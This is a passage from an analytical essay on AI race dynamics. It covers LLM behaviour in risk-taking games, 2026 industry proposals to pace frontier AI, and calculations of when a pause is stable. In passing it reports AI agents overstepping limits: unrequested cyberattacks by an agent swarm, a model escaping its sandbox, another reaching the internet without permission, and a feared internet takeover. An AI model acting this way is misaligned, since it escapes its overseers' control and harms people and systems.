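The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to the theory. It almost always made unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices only 22 percent of the time over the first five rounds.

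People differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, both starting with each side choosing safe development. GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human one, but an average is a poor guide to how a player will respond to a particular rival.

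These results are weak evidence about how AI systems would treat a real danger. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races. The results also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model to play as a risk-taking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model also may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the group of seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

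### From a few euros to a catastrophe

In the theory, only the ratio between the loss and the temptation matters, so a game played for a few euros could in principle model a contest between states. But experiments have used only small ratios. Barrett and Dannenberg's €15 loss was about three times the €5.25 that a student could gain by dropping out. Compton's limit implied a vastly higher ratio, and no experimenter can create one close to it.

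The players also had none of their own money at stake. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody would leave with a loss, and Domingos and Han's players risked only a bonus. People who could lose their lives might be more careful. On the other hand, the students could watch groups fail in five practice rounds, which may have made them more careful than people facing a real risk of extinction, who would get no practice.

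The experiments are more informative about which conditions help people reach the safe equilibrium. Groups usually reached it when they knew where the danger began and could exchange non-binding promises. But the students in these groups had nothing to win from one another, so those who bought chips lost only the price of the chips. A company that slows down may lose the market to a rival.

A closer test would combine a prize with a shared loss and vary the size of the loss. In the build-or-pause game, for example, pairs could face a 20 percent risk of disaster, with a €1 prize for winning and a €1 penalty for losing. Raising the shared loss from €5 to €19 would greatly reduce the trust needed to pause. If people respond to a shared loss as the theory assumes, many more pairs should pause.

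## The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI, read against the thresholds

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked for a slower race while continuing to compete in it. Some have also said how likely they think a catastrophe is, so we can calculate how large the shared loss would have to be for restraint to be stable.

### What the companies proposed

In the first of these calls, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch on July 28, and the number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for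 the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

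- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Luo Yidan (2026) reports in the *Beijing News* that Demis Hassabis called the plan a step in the right direction.

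On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where tied firms advance only as fast as the safety threshold does.

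Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick for such limits. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but warned of drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains two of them. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. Perplexity also misses gains from later training, which is why OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

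A company could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still race, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan thinks this might be the more dangerous path. This shift would also weaken restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where firms hold back only if they expect rivals to notice cheating soon.

### What the stated risks imply

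Solved for the loss instead of the risk, the build-or-pause game's condition for stable restraint at a risk of q is

D/W > (1 − q)/q.

Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in October 2023, and in September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Musk put the risk that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 percent in March 2024. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said 15 percent in November 2023. Hassabis called the risk "non-negligible" in July 2025 and Altman has called it "not zero", but neither description is precise enough to calculate a ratio from.

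The companies are not proposing to stop, however. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. Suppose that two companies keep building under a pacing agreement that halves the risk of disaster. If there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser ends up where it started. A company that breaks the agreement brings back the full risk but is certain to win if there is no disaster. If the full risk is 10 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9W − 0.1D and keeping it is worth 0.475W − 0.05D, so pacing is stable if D is more than 8.5 times W. For a full risk of q, D/W has to exceed 1/q − 1.5.

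| Who gave the estimate | Risk | Loss needed for a stable pause | Loss needed for stable pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | 3 times the prize | 2.5 times the prize |
| Musk, 2024 (upper figure) | 20% | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| Khan, 2023 | 15% | 5.7 times | 5.2 times |
| Amodei, 2023, and Musk, 2024 (lower figures) | 10% | 9 times | 8.5 times |
| For comparison | 2% | 49 times | 48.5 times |

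A pacing agreement needs about the same potential loss as a pause to be stable only because of the assumption that pacing halves the risk. If pacing cut a 10 percent risk to 9 percent, the loss would have to be 44.5 times the prize. Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can teach researchers much more about alignment than those of 2023 could. Whether he is right matters as much to the stability of an agreement as the size of the catastrophe. Fear of defeat also matters, as in the RAND model. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the loss needed for pacing rises from the table's 8.5 times the prize to 18 times, while the loss needed for a pause stays at 9 times.

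These ratios are low for a catastrophe as large as extinction. Even the selfish ratio of six, based on Jones's figures, is enough for a stable pause at 15 percent or more, though not at 10 percent. Anyone who also counts other people's lives would usually get a much higher ratio.

The disaster that Amodei describes in most detail is a more capable swarm of agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which he worries could happen within 6 to 12 months. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If winning were worth even 1 percent of that, or $300 billion, and Anthropic bore $300 billion in damage by itself, the loss would only equal the prize, and the break-even risk would be 50 percent. Fear of such a disaster would not make a profit-seeking company hold back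 at any of the probabilities in the table. The case for restraint therefore depends on the larger disasters that Amodei expects to become possible later.

The stated probabilities are also rough, because people gave them in conversation and about outcomes that ranged from things going badly to the end of humanity. More importantly, the probabilities describe what the whole industry might cause, while the formula needs the risk from a contestant's own attempt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic lowers the total risk by setting an example that others follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

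This difference could explain why a company would sincerely want everybody else to stop, yet still build if they did. Suppose it estimates a 25 percent risk of catastrophe from a rival's attempt and a 2 percent risk from its own. If the loss is 20 times the prize, W, it expects a rival's attempt to do more harm than good, but its own to be worth 0.98W − 0.4W, or 0.58W. At any loss between 3 and 49 times the prize, it would judge that a lone builder as risky as its rivals should hold back, but that it should go ahead itself.

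### Racing while asking to slow down

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei wrote in November that everything was happening faster.

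Continued racing alongside such alarm has at least three explanations. The companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma, they may be in a stag hunt without enough trust to stop, or each may think its own system is the safest, as in Tan's saviour premium. Companies in all three situations could want a rule that binds everyone, so their public support for one does not separate the explanations. Other observations would:

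| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt without trust | Belief that one's own system is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals verifiably slow down | Company keeps racing | Company slows down | Company slows down only if its own risk is above the break-even risk |
| Evaluators find its system no safer than its rivals' | No change | No change | Company becomes less eager to lead |

Nobody has yet made either observation. Companies' stated intentions fit a stag hunt somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI and how it allocates computing power, and the company expects those figures to change if pacing were coordinated. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could easily say the same.

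OpenAI paused frontier training, at least briefly, in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again on September 26, after another agent had reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If pausing alone left the danger unchanged, a company would not pause in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where it expected its rivals to race. OpenAI may have thought that pausing reduced the danger, as it does when the faulty system is the company's own. It may also have feared lawsuits and lost customers, which are losses its rivals would not share.

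A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of capacity. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down, but the shortage does not explain why the pauses followed security failures. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop to repair its own system, but weak evidence about whether it would give up a lead to make the whole industry safer.

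If company leaders believe the probabilities they state, and count extinction as a loss many times larger than the prize, the most natural reading is that they are in a stag hunt without trust. But Amodei's account fits at least as well with the belief that one's own laboratory is safer than its rivals. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. A lone actor would follow the same rule, and Anthropic would apply it using its own estimate of the risk.

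Embedded evaluators could help rivals learn whether a company had really slowed down and how safe its systems were, but early experience shows how difficult this is. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Rivals must therefore trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

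The law also complicates the test, because companies may fail to agree for legal reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that companies may avoid even beneficial cooperation for fear of antitrust scrutiny, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support.

Countries trust each other even less. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that America could begin alone. They say a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American algorithms. If so, America would give up less of its lead by slowing down, and would need to trust China less before doing it. The argument weakens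 as Chinese companies depend less on American work.

### If pacing protects incumbents

Critics suspect a commercial motive behind these calls. Fudenberg and Koh mention the warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Karpf accepts that a commercial race could be disastrous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Before the September essay, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused the company of seeking rules that would cement its dominance.

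Such a motive would make restraint easier to sustain. Let M be the extra profit that each incumbent earns if all of them slow down and a rule keeps newcomers out. A joint pause is now worth M instead of 0, and at a 10 percent risk it is stable if

D > 9W − 10M.

If M is half the prize, the loss has to be only 4 times the prize instead of 9. If M is more than 90 percent of the prize, the incumbents will keep to a pause even if a catastrophe would cost them nothing. Their support for a pause would then be no evidence that they fear a catastrophe. The pause would still reduce the danger, but at the expense of customers and excluded competitors.

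A company earns M only if the rule binds everyone, so this motive explains calls for regulation better than it explains OpenAI's decision to pause alone. Luo notes that the calls come from the leading companies, but also reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing this year, saying much safety work remained.

The kind of limit a leading company supports is a better clue to its motives than how sincere it seems. A leader that accepts a ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, gives up a valuable advantage because slower companies can catch up while it waits. A limit on the rate of progress, like the one Amodei suggests, preserves the leader's advantage if it applies equally to everyone, so a leader that supports only this kind of limit may be protecting its position. But limiting the rate of progress is also a reasonable response to AI that accelerates its own development,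 so supporting it does not prove a selfish motive.

Incumbents that set their own limits might also choose the wrong pace, like the firms that take turns racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That is a reason to let someone who does not share in the profits set the limits.
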